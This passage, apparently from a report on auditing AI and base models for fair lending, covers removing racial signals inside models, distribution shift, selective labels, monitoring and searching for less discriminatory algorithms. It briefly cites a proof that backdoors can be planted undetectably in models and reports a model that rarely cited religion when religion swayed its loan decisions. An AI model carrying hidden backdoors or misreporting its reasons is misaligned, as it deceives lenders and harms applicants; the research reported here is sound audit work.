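Here v is the original representation, u is the race direction (with length 1), v·u is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If white-named résumés average 2 along the race direction and Black-named ones average 4, every résumé moves to 3.

The correction reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was whether the applicant belonged to an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. Removing names from the résumés would not have helped in that case.

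Removing the racial signal also gives better evidence than steering that a model's internal encoding of race affects its decisions in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that adding a signal, as steering does, can show that it is enough to produce a behaviour in a given context, while removing it can show whether the behaviour depended on it. When Karvonen and Marks removed the racial signal, most of the gap that realistic prompts had produced disappeared.

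The correction lowered scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it also raised Gemma-3-12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. If the two groups were equal in size, raising one group's rate to close even a 12-point gap would raise the average by only 6 points, so the correction must have changed something else as well. A lender would have to reset its approval cut-off and check again how well the model predicts default.

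Results in other tasks have been more modest. Cook and Kazinnik used a similar method on their simulated mortgage applicants and narrowed the racial gap by about a third on average, and by 70% at best. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, reduced a small Gemma model's bias in university admissions by 37–57%, but the correction could fail when they changed the prompt format. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering reduced the effect of race in TabPFN, the base model for tabular data, but one version lowered accuracy by about 5%.

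Making a model less aware of race can also increase its implicit bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared versions of Llama 3 70B before and after training meant to make it safe and helpful. The later version gave fewer openly biased answers but associated "black" more strongly with guilt and weapons, apparently because it tended to read an ambiguous "black" as a colour rather than a race.

A lender can often take the simpler step of removing the name before the model reads the file. Telling the model to ignore the name is less reliable. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), such instructions removed only part of the race and gender bias and sometimes made it worse.

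### Who can look inside, and when it is worth doing

Steering and correction both require reading and changing a model's representations while it runs. A lender can do this with a downloadable model such as Gemma, Llama or Qwen if it has the staff and the computers. Cook and Kazinnik expect banks to prefer such models, partly because applicants' data then stay in-house. With GPT, Claude or Gemini, only the supplier can run these tests or let someone else run them. Although Marks works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the study tested Claude only through its answers and applied the correction only to open-weight models.

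Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require suppliers to show that adding demographic differences at the sensitive layers does not systematically change decisions. A pass mark would be hard to choose, because many models that can recognise a name might fail if the tester multiplies the difference by 40. Suppliers could instead report the smallest addition that changes decisions and compare it with additions of the same size in random directions. A regulator would still have to decide how large an addition corresponds to a realistic risk.

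Internal tests are most relevant when a lender feeds the base model's representations directly into a credit score. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), models encoded pictures of nurses and florists as female but sometimes answered "male" when forced to choose. A statistical model trained on such representations could use information that never appears in the base model's answers. The lender could still measure the resulting gap by calculating the AIR of the finished score.

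Testing the model's internals might also give early warning. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified an internal measure of expertise that influenced hiring decisions. This measure differed by race and gender even where the decisions did not directly show a difference. A lender that found something similar would have one more reason to repeat its paired tests whenever the prompt changes.

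The most useful way to trace where a bias came from is to compare versions of a model from different stages of training. Tripathy and Buckmann suspect that instruction tuning taught Gemma to suppress racial associations, but they could not test this on decisions because the version without instruction tuning approved every application. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) linked instruction tuning to stronger preferences between groups in a hiring experiment, including a roughly fivefold increase in the advantage of Black candidates. In Olmo-3-32B, the effect of race on the internal hiring signal shifted in the same direction.

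Most lenders would probably gain more from better tests of a model's answers than from examining its internals. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated method that needs no access to the weights. A language model reads sample applications and suggests details that might influence decisions. The method then compares pairs of applications with and without each detail, in growing batches, and drops details that seem to have no effect. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants described as belonging to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Across lending, hiring and university admissions, the method also found effects that earlier manual tests had not covered, such as a preference based on how formally the applicant wrote.

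The method takes its suggestions from just 30 sample applications, however, so it may never propose a detail that none of them contains.

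## When the applicants change after the test

A flaw that affects few applicants in a fairness test can do far more harm later if more people like them apply, as with the foreign deposits. Because the lender has not seen the base model's training data, it has little idea which new applicants the model will misjudge.

### The same model with different applicants

Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of applicants with long credit histories in both groups. Among applicants with short histories, it approves 65% of the comparison group but only 20% of the protected group, because the base model misreads the documents that people in the protected group supply in place of a credit record. At first, 5% of the applicants in each group have short histories, so the protected group's approval rate is

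0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.675

The lender then advertises to young people and recent immigrants, and the share with short histories rises to 50% in both groups.

| Short histories | Approved, comparison group | Approved, protected group | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of applicants | 69.75% | 67.5% | 0.97 |
| 50% of applicants | 67.5% | 45% | 0.67 |

The AIR falls from a level no lender would investigate to well below 0.80, even though the model would still make the same decision on every file in the original test.

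The first test contained the evidence, but the lender missed it by looking only at the total. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the overall gap of 2.25 points is about one standard error, which could easily be chance. But 50 people in each group had short histories, and the model approved 10 of them in one group and about 32 in the other, a gap of about five standard errors.

### Three kinds of shift

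In a covariate shift, the applicants' characteristics change, but people with the same characteristics repay as often as before. The example above is a covariate shift if people with short histories repay as often after the advertising campaign as before. In a label shift, the share of applicants who would repay changes, but the mix of characteristics within each group, those who would repay and those who would default, stays the same. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) defines both types of shift separately for each demographic group.

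Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what happens when a label shift affects groups differently. A group's approval rate is

approval rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

where π is the share of the group that would repay, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of those people whom the model approves, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of future defaulters whom it approves. Suppose the model approves 80% of good borrowers and 30% of future defaulters in both groups, and 90% of each group would repay. It approves 75% of each group, and the AIR is 1. If layoffs then reduce the protected group's repayment share to 70%, its approval rate drops to 65% and the AIR to 0.87, which is below the 0.90 threshold that Relman Colfax used for Upstart.

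The model still satisfies equalized odds, a fairness criterion that requires the same TPR and the same FPR in each group. Asiaee and Aryan prove that such a shift never breaks this criterion. They also prove that if a model can separate good borrowers from bad, its approval rates cannot be equal across groups both before and after the shift, unless the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other. In their simulated data, the gap in error rates stayed near 0.03, while the gap in approval rates grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2.

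The relation between features and repayment can also change. If a delivery company cuts its drivers' pay guarantees, a bank statement that used to indicate a safe borrower may now indicate a risky one. The model still approves the same files, so the AIR doesn't change, but the model's predictions get worse. A supplier can cause a similar problem by updating a base model. If the new version rates everyone's income as more stable, a conventional score that uses the rating will give it the wrong weight.

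Lenders' own decisions can change the applicant pool. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lender that approves more people from a group with lower credit scores to narrow the gap between groups. If the new borrowers default more often, the group's average score falls and the gap may widen. Applicants also respond to lenders, for example by changing whatever they think the model rewards.

These shifts call for different remedies, so it helps to find out which one has occurred. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats identifying the shift as a separate task from deciding whether to retrain.

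### Models moved between states and hospitals

The best-known experiments on whether a model stays fair when it is used on a different population rely on census and medical data, and their models are now several years old. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built prediction tasks from large US Census Bureau surveys. In one task, they trained a model on one state's residents to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested it in all 50 states. Its accuracy and the racial gap in its predictions varied substantially from state to state, in ways that were hard to predict.

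The researchers then adjusted each group's cut-off so that the model predicted high incomes equally often for each racial group in the state where they had trained it. The adjustment did not reliably equalize these rates in other states. On national data, the same kind of adjustment reduced the gap between white and Black people from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

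Time made less difference than place. A national model trained on 2014 data had an almost constant racial gap through 2018, though its accuracy fell slightly. The American economy grew throughout, so the result may not hold in a recession. Chen and colleagues also found that the gap between men and women could widen over the same period when they reused a model within a single state.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to identify skin conditions from 12,024 American cases. On other American cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of conditions, and their photographs also differed. Among older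 women with one type of skin growth, for example, the median number of photographs was five instead of three. None of the simple shifts described above fits this case on its own.

Their other experiment shows that correcting a model for one population can widen the accuracy gap in another. They trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it in cardiac units. Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both places, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. When the researchers corrected the model's error rates by age using the general units' data, the accuracy gap fell to 0.8 points in those units but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units. A lender that chooses a less discriminatory alternative using data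 on last year's applicants runs the same risk, so it should repeat the comparison when the applicants change.

### How much a limited shift can do

Chen and colleagues asked how large the gap in approval rates could become if the shift stays within some limit. For a covariate shift, they proved that

new gap ≤ old gap + √(β₁(1 − β₁)V₁) + √(β₂(1 − β₂)V₂)

where β is a group's original approval rate and V measures how much its mix of applicants has changed. To calculate V, the lender gives each type of applicant a weight, the new share divided by the old one, and takes the variance of the weights across the original applicants.

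In the example with short credit histories, the weights are 10 for short histories and 0.53 for long ones, so V is about 4.3. The formula then limits the gap to 194 percentage points, which is no help because a gap cannot exceed 100. If the share with short histories rises only from 5% to 10%, the limit is about 24 points, while the actual gap is 4.5 points. The limits are so high because they cover the worst case for how the model treats the types of applicant that become more common.

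The limit for a label shift is tighter. It is the sum of the groups' changes in repayment share, multiplied by the difference between TPR and FPR. For the layoffs, the limit is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 percentage points, which equals the gap that appeared. A model that better separates borrowers who repay from those who don't can therefore develop a larger approval gap when repayment rates change.

On census data from about 1.6 million people, the label-shift limit overstated the actual changes between 2014 and 2018 but had the right order of magnitude. For models moved between states, the covariate-shift limit on this gap was useful only for some cut-offs. A lender could use such limits to identify a risky move, but could seldom use them to prove that a model will keep passing a four-fifths test.

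### Credit data and newer base models

Recent credit studies mostly measure either fairness or the effect of a shift on a base model, and rarely both. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) followed conventional credit models across several test years. With an unchanged model, the racial gap in approval rates ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03 overall and from 0.01 to 0.08 among creditworthy people. The fluctuations were largest in 2020–2021, but the recession conditions in those years were simulated.

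*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine base models for tabular data, including several versions of TabPFN, on three tasks. One task was predicting who would repay a home-equity credit line, and its shifted test data had a different share of good borrowers. Across the tasks, AUC typically fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 on the shifted data. The larger drop is 15 times the difference between the two models that the invented lender compared earlier, so a change in applicants can reduce accuracy more than switching to a fairer model would. The researchers did not measure fairness.

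Liu and colleagues measured this for TabPFN. They removed 70% of the women who worked long hours from a set of census records, then gave the model 500 of the remaining records as examples. The gap in its predictions, averaged over race and sex, was 0.23, up from 0.16 with examples from the complete data. The gap for logistic regression, a much simpler method, rose from 0.13 to 0.21. But on law school data, removing high-scoring minority students narrowed TabPFN's gap from 0.19 to 0.15. A lender's past borrowers are also a selected group, and the lender can't tell from these results whether that selection will make the model look fairer or less fair.

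They also gave the models an artificial feature that tracked the right answer in training, then reversed the relationship in the test. TabPFN kept at least 82% of its predictions on three datasets, but only 27% on the law school data, where its accuracy dropped to 21%. Real economic changes are seldom so extreme, but the experiment shows how differently one base model can respond to the same kind of change.

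A lender can update a model like TabPFN for new applicants without retraining it, by replacing the past loans it uses as examples. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* applied such models to defaults in the same way. But each replacement can change the model's decisions, so the lender has to test it again.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* found that balanced data improved language models' fairness results by 36.2% to 138.4%, so a score from a balanced benchmark may overstate the fairness of a model that will serve an unbalanced population. In *Accept or Deny?*, adding worked examples to the prompt improved predictions by 4.9% to 59.6%, but the effect on fairness differed across the Ghanaian, German and American loan data. No published study seems to follow a base model used by a lender through a real change in the lender's applicants.

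### Applicants the lender refused

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The AIR avoids this problem because approval rates require no repayment data. But a lender may also want to know whether applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, a criterion called equal opportunity. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the difference in this chance between groups is always zero if the lender measures it only among approved applicants. Suppose 100 applicants in each group would repay, and the lender approves 90 in one group and 60 in the other. Its repayment records cover only the people it approved, so the approval rate calculated from them is 100% for both groups.

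The lender can predict the missing outcomes, but the predictions may be wrong by different amounts for different groups. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, the measured difference between the groups' repayment rates is then

measured difference = true difference + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and e is the average prediction error for those people. The invented lender with the 15-point approval gap refuses 55% of the protected group. If it underestimates their repayment rate by 10 points and is right about the comparison group, its measured difference is off by 5.5 points.

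More data on approved borrowers does not solve this. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) instead assumes a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and unobserved people with the same characteristics. If 90% of approved applicants with a certain profile repay, and the odds can differ by up to a factor of two, then between 82% and 95% of refused applicants with that profile would have repaid. The repayment records cannot narrow this range, and the factor of two has to come from another source.

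Some statistical corrections for missing outcomes use a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but had no separate influence on approval. Lenders will struggle to find one, because credit models tend to use whatever predicts repayment. A weak shadow variable can make estimates less accurate than they would be with no correction. In a simulation with 500 cases in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), one method had a typical error of 0.733 without extra stabilisation, compared with 0.497 for ignoring the missing outcomes.

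A more direct approach is to lend to a randomly chosen group without applying the model, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests. The lender then sees outcomes it would otherwise have missed, but it loses money on some of the loans, and some borrowers end up with debts they can't repay.

Choosing whose outcomes to obtain can reduce how many a lender needs. In a test on loans with known repayment, Mansouri hid some outcomes, then revealed about 16% of them. Choosing the most informative ones removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, compared with 16% when choosing at random. Those outcomes already existed, but a real lender would have to make the loan or find out how the applicant repaid someone else.

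### Rare conditions

A test can also miss a flaw because the circumstances that trigger it are rare. Suppose a model makes a certain serious error on a share p of all files. The probability of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that the lender cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%, which is approximately

p = 3 / n

Even if a model passes all 3,000 tests, its error rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, a lender that processes 200,000 applications a year could make the error about 200 times. If all 200 cases involve the same small group, they may account for much of that group's applications.

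If one file in 500 contains the triggering circumstance, a random sample of 3,000 includes about six such files. Even if all six results are correct, the error rate on such files could still be as high as 39%. To lower that limit to 1%, the lender needs about 300 such files, all with correct results, so it has to look for them or construct them.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A lender that makes 3,000 files by changing the figures in 30 templates has much less evidence than 3,000 independent files would provide, because a model that handles one version of a template correctly tends to handle the others correctly too, as Toles and colleagues found with mortgage documents.

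A flaw is even harder to find if someone has hidden it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted faults cannot be found by querying a model.

### What monitoring can recover

After deployment, the lender can calculate approval rates for each type of applicant as well as for each protected group, but in small subgroups it can detect only large gaps. With approval rates near 70%, a gap has to reach about 4 percentage points to be statistically significant with 1,000 people in each group, and about 18 points with 50. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends calculating the smallest detectable gap for each subgroup, so that a lender doesn't mistake a lack of data for a pass. The lender can combine several months of applications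 to get a larger sample, but will then notice changes later.

Tests that depend on repayment need more data. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor needed an average of 2,711 queries to clear one model on equal opportunity when it could see only the decisions, and 1,060 when it could see the scores. The auditor often could not reach a conclusion about models that moderately exceeded the permitted gap.

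If the lender expects a particular change, it can reweight its existing test. To estimate the effect of short credit histories rising from 5% to 50% of applicants, it counts each applicant with a short history 10 times and each of the others 0.53 times. The lender could have used this method to predict the AIR of 0.67 before the advertising campaign began. The estimate would be rough, with a 95% range of about 0.57 to 0.78, because 1,000 reweighted applicants provide only as much information as about 190 ordinary ones. That whole range is still low enough to justify a closer look. Reweighting cannot account for applicants missing from the test altogether, such as the first people to submit statements in a new language.

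For those applicants, the lender can run the model without acting on its decisions while staff handle the applications as usual. This gives the lender a sample of the new population before the model can harm anyone. Schrouff and colleagues suggest a similar observation period for medical models.

The lender should also rerun a fixed set of files after each supplier update and on a schedule, as with the mortgage test pairs. Comparing the old and new decisions file by file can reveal changes that cancel out in the average.

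The same files can also help show why a result changed. If the AIR falls from 0.97 in March to 0.80 in September, the lender can run September's system on March's files. If the AIR is still 0.97, the change in applicants probably caused the fall. If it is 0.80, the system has changed, and the base model is the likely cause if the lender has changed nothing else. A lender that tests only new applicants cannot tell which explanation is right. But even when the change in applicants caused the fall, the flaw may have been in the base model all along, as in the example with short histories.

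Repayment data take much longer. If a lender counts someone as a defaulter only after a loan has gone unpaid for 90 days, the first defaults appear months after the loans begin, and most appear later. A lender that judges loans after two years will not have complete results for loans made in January 2026 until January 2028. The supplier may have replaced the base model several times by then, so the results would describe an old version. If the lender kept the original documents, it can run them through the current version and compare the predictions with whether the borrowers repaid.

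Statistical methods can shorten the wait. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) combined a few cases with known outcomes and many without. This reduced the variance of their fairness estimates by about half in two medical audits, roughly as much as doubling the number of known outcomes would. The method could suit recent loans that are still being repaid, if they resemble the older ones. It is less suitable for refused applicants, who differ from approved ones by design.

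Asiaee and Aryan show how to estimate a group's new repayment rate before any loans default. In the layoffs example, the approval rate of 65% implies a repayment share of

(0.65 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.70

The lender could use this as an early warning, but it needs good estimates of the TPR and FPR, which depend partly on applicants it refused. The method also assumes that the features of good borrowers and of bad borrowers haven't changed. If the relation between features and repayment has changed, the estimate will be wrong, and the lender may not find out until the loans default.

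## Searching for a fairer model when the base model cannot be changed

When a fairness test shows that a lender's model treats groups differently, the lender needs to find a fairer one. The usual ways of doing so rely on retraining the whole system, but a lender that buys its base model from a supplier can retrain only the parts it added.

### The search as an optimisation problem

An LDA search starts from an existing model h₀ and looks through a class H of possible models for the one that solves

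minimise D(h) over all h in H, subject to L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε

Here D is the disparity, such as the difference in approval rates, L is the prediction error, and ε is the loss of performance the lender will tolerate. The invented lender's alternative model raised the AIR from 0.75 to 0.84 and lowered the AUC by 0.004. That model qualifies if the lender tolerates a drop of 0.005, but not if the lender tolerates none. The choice of H matters just as much, because the search can find only the best model in that class.

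Fairer models often exist because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) call this model multiplicity in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. If two models each misjudge 200 of 1,000 applicants, one may wrongly refuse mostly women while the other wrongly refuses as many men as women. Very accurate models can differ less in this way because they make fewer mistakes.

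The simplest search method is drop-one analysis. The lender removes one variable, retrains the model, measures D and L, then puts the variable back and tries the next. With 40 variables, this gives 40 candidates out of about a trillion possible combinations. The method works badly when variables carry similar information. If an applicant's postcode and bank branch both track race, a model retrained without one will rely on the other, so removing either one hardly changes the gap, even if removing both would narrow it considerably.

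A lender can instead train many candidates with different variables, settings and random starting points, then keep the fairest one within the tolerance. Or it can tune for both goals at once, by training the model to minimise

L(h) + λ D(h)

where λ sets how much error the lender will accept to reduce the disparity. Repeating this with larger and larger values of λ produces a range of trade-offs to choose from. But the training process then uses demographic data, which many lenders avoid.

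### How lenders search

In 35 interviews by Black and colleagues, most participants who discussed search methods named drop-one as their main method. A former regulator said companies tend to do no more than drop or change variables. One engineer said drop-one "doesn't work anymore", and most participants thought complex AI systems needed newer methods.

A few firms did much more, building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within their 1–2% tolerance. Another engineer got far better results with generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, than with drop-one. At the other extreme, one lawyer's firm often skipped the statistical tests if a model used ordinary credit data, partly because it was not sure what it would change.

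Firms that keep demographic data from model builders do so because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. One lender gives its builders an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can run it, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could infer the demographics. Such a limit would also rule out a search through thousands of candidate models. Other firms use an automated search that trains the candidates without demographic data and uses that data only to compare the finished models.

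Firms also test some models more thoroughly than others. One interviewee said that the closer a model is to the consumer, the higher the fair lending risk. A firm that tests on this basis might review a base model that reads bank statements less thoroughly than the credit score that uses its output, even though the base model's reading errors carry through to the score.

The interviewees came from dozens of organisations, but not from small lenders or state regulators, and they spoke before the federal rule change of 2026. Many said fear of regulators was the main reason the work got done, so some lenders may search less now.

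### Finding an alternative or certifying that none exists

A search for a fairer model may fail because the lender did not try the right one. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that searches all linear classifiers and can either find a less discriminatory alternative or show that none of them qualifies. Linear classifiers multiply each variable by a weight, add up the results and approve every applicant whose total is above a cut-off.

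They require the alternative to do about as well as the existing model on both the share of good borrowers it refuses and the share of future defaulters it approves. A limit on total errors would be too weak, because a model could meet it by replacing wrongful refusals with bad loans, which usually cost the lender more.

The search program repeatedly divides the possible models into smaller sets and discards any set that cannot contain a better model. As it runs, it reports the smallest disparity found so far and a lower bound that no model in the class can beat. Suppose the existing model has a gap of 12 percentage points and the program has found a model with a gap of 4. If the lower bound is also 4, that model is the best in the class. If the bound is only 1, a better model may still exist. If a search instead gives a lower bound of 11.5, the lender has a certificate that no linear model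 can narrow the gap by more than half a point, so the class contains no worthwhile alternative.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits using three public datasets, two kinds of existing model and three sets of conditions. They found a model with less disparity in every audit, and in 14 the program proved that this was the best linear model. On fresh data, the disparity was still smaller in 15 of the 18 audits.

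Performance did not always hold up as well. In one audit of German loan data, the alternative model met both performance requirements on the data used for the search. On fresh data, it approved 62.3% of future defaulters, compared with 34.4% for the existing model. It also refused fewer good borrowers, but few lenders would call the two models equivalent. The search used data on only about 200 people, so the program could find weights that worked well for them but not for most other people.

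As an extreme example of this problem, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a rule that approves everyone in last year's data who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new, but it is useless. They conclude that a court cannot recognise an LDA from measurements alone and must also judge whether the model can reasonably be expected to work on new applicants, partly by asking whether it is much more complicated than the original. They also prove that finding the fairest model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case in a practical amount of time, but argue that this is unlikely to stop lenders from finding good alternatives.

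The performance requirements are also hard to check because lenders do not know which refused applicants would have repaid. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, allow for every possible pattern of repayment among those applicants. Their method covers all decision rules that use a given set of inputs, not just linear ones. When no repayment pattern could justify the existing rule, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the refused applicants would have done. They have not yet applied the method to real data. Its results also depend on the inputs, so if a base model supplies them, the method cannot show what better inputs would allow.

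### When a lender can stop searching

A lender that trains candidate models at random could go on indefinitely, since the next one might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when the lender can reasonably stop. If training one more model costs c, and the lender values each unit of reduction in the gap at b, it should stop once the expected reduction from another model falls below c/b.

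The lender doesn't know the expected reduction, but it can calculate an upper limit. After t models (two or more), the limit at 95% confidence is

u × [1 − (20(t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

where u is the smallest gap found so far. The part in square brackets is the highest plausible chance that the next model will beat the best one. Multiplying by u allows for the most optimistic case, in which the better model has no gap at all. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, the limit is 1.1 points after 60 models and about 0.1 after 1,000.

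To test the method, Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million small models on census and mortgage data. Among models of the same type, approval gaps often differed by about 20 points, but accuracy usually differed by less than 5. After about 60 models, each extra one reduced the gap by hundredths of a percentage point. The formula gives a more conservative estimate because it does not assume any particular distribution of gaps. Training cost about $0.00004 per model. A large lender has far more data, so each model would cost more to train and the models would probably differ less.

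The guarantee applies to one training procedure, which the lender has to fix in advance. After training 1,000 models, the lender may know that one more run of the same procedure is not worth the money, but a different kind of model could still do much better.

Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, therefore recommend searching across types of model ("horizontally") as well as within one type ("vertically"). They work with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation. They compared five conventional types of model on mortgage records from 2021. The gap between white and Black applicants in one error rate ranged from 5 percentage points for a method that copies outcomes from the most similar past cases to 24 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forest was also the most accurate.

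However, the records do not include repayment outcomes, so the researchers measured accuracy by assuming that every approved applicant would repay and every refused one would default. A model therefore scored well by reproducing past lenders' decisions, including any discriminatory ones. This makes the experiment better evidence that the type of model affects the gap than that any one type is best for a lender.

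### Searching from outside the company

A borrower who sues a lender usually has less data, money and expertise than the lender. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the borrower could show, without building one, that a fairer model is possible. The borrower would train as few as seven small models, plot their error against their disparity, and fit a formula that predicts the best trade-off a much larger model could reach. If the lender's model is far from that trade-off, a fairer model that performs equally well should exist.

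To apply the formula, the claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and the approximate sizes of the disputed model and its training set. Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on artificial data. They acknowledge that the information is harder to get when the model was built by a third party that is not being sued, as a base model normally would be. Even with this information, the claimant might be able to show only that the supplier could have trained a fairer model, not that the lender could have.

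They mention in passing that the claimant could take the simpler route of pointing to a competing product that works as well and discriminates less. This may be the more practical approach for base models.

### What a fixed base model rules out

A lender that uses a base model P can vary the prompt, the fine-tuning (if the supplier allows it), any model it trains on P's outputs, and the approval cut-off. Its class H then contains only systems built on P. Suppose the invented lender somehow searches all of them, while another team does the same with a rival base model Q:

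| | Best system built on P | Best system built on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, comparison group (of 1,000) | 600 | 600 |
| Approved, protected group (of 1,000) | 468 | 516 |
| AIR | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.741 | 0.741 |

A certificate that no system built on P has an AIR above 0.78 at this AUC would be correct. But the lender could approve 48 more of every 1,000 applicants in the protected group by switching to Q, with no loss of AUC. A regulator who saw only the certificate might wrongly conclude that the remaining gap was unavoidable.

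Adapting P may not close the gap because P may have discarded information that the lender needs. Suppose P reads the bank statements of 100 delivery drivers and labels every driver's income "unstable". Eighty of them would repay and 20 would default, and the lender approves only people with at least a 90% chance of repaying. If the files are otherwise alike, any model that works from P's labels has to treat all 100 drivers the same. It gives each an 80% chance of repaying, so the lender refuses them all. If Q can tell steady earners from unsteady ones, the lender can approve the 80 who would repay. A better prompt might get P to report more detail, and fine-tuning might teach it the distinction, but neither is certain to work.

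A certificate for everything built on P is also unrealistic. The program that Gillis and colleagues used could search all linear models that take P's outputs as inputs, but not every possible prompt. Hays and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could apply to randomly sampled prompts. However, developers normally rewrite a prompt after seeing how the last one performed, and the rule's guarantee does not cover this kind of adaptive search.

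Testing a prompt also costs far more than training one of their small models. If the lender tests a prompt on 2,000 applications and pays the supplier one cent for each, the test costs $20, or 500,000 times as much. Trying 1,000 prompts would cost $20,000, and the lender might learn more by spending part of that on a second base model.

### Why dropping one number from an embedding says little

Some lenders may use a base model to turn an application's text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and use this to calculate a credit score. The lender can apply drop-one analysis by deleting the numbers one at a time, but this may work less well than deleting columns from a credit file. Each column has a meaning, such as income, while a single number in an embedding may not correspond to any one fact, and information about race may be spread thinly over the whole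 list.

Suppose an embedding has 1,000 numbers, and each is on average a tenth of a standard deviation higher for one group than for the other, independently of the rest. From any one number, a model could guess which of two equally large groups an applicant belongs to only 52% of the time. Together, the numbers separate the groups by

0.1 × √1,000 = 3.162 standard deviations

which is enough to guess correctly 94% of the time. Without one of the numbers, the separation is 0.1 × √999, or 3.161. The lender could repeat this 1,000 times, see almost no change in the AIR each time, and wrongly conclude that the embedding has nothing to do with the gap.

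The result also depends on how the supplier happens to arrange the information in the embedding. Rotating the embedding mixes its numbers together reversibly, so no information is lost, and an ordinary linear model retrained on the rotated version could make exactly the same predictions. But dropping the first number of the rotated version would remove different information from dropping the first number of the original.

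The lender learns more by removing the whole embedding and retraining the score. If accuracy then drops too far, the lender can instead remove only the direction in the embedding that separates the groups, much as Karvonen and Marks did inside language models. This requires demographic data, and the lender has to check whether what remains still predicts race.

### Replacing the base model

The lender can switch to Q without knowing why P has a lower AIR. In a legal article, Black and Koepke find that a less discriminatory alternative does not always have to be exactly as effective and may involve some extra cost.

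How much extra cost a firm must accept for a fairer model is unsettled. According to Hays and colleagues, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then wrote in 2023 that an alternative would not fail merely because it cost somewhat more. Neither statement covers the cost of changing suppliers.

That cost could be large, because the lender would have to rewrite its prompts, retrain whatever it built on P's outputs, reset the approval cut-off and repeat its tests. Suppose switching costs $300,000 and 10,000 people from the protected group apply each year. With Q, the lender would make 480 more loans a year. If it earned $250 on each, it would recover the cost in two and a half years, but Q's supplier might replace Q before then.

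Q may also have flaws that P lacks. It could narrow the racial gap but widen the gap between older and younger applicants. One engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders have to check a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, and interviewees found it hard to reduce every disparity at once. Switching to Q also would not help with a flaw that both models share, like the misreading of foreign names that appeared in all seven models.

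### Adding a corrective layer

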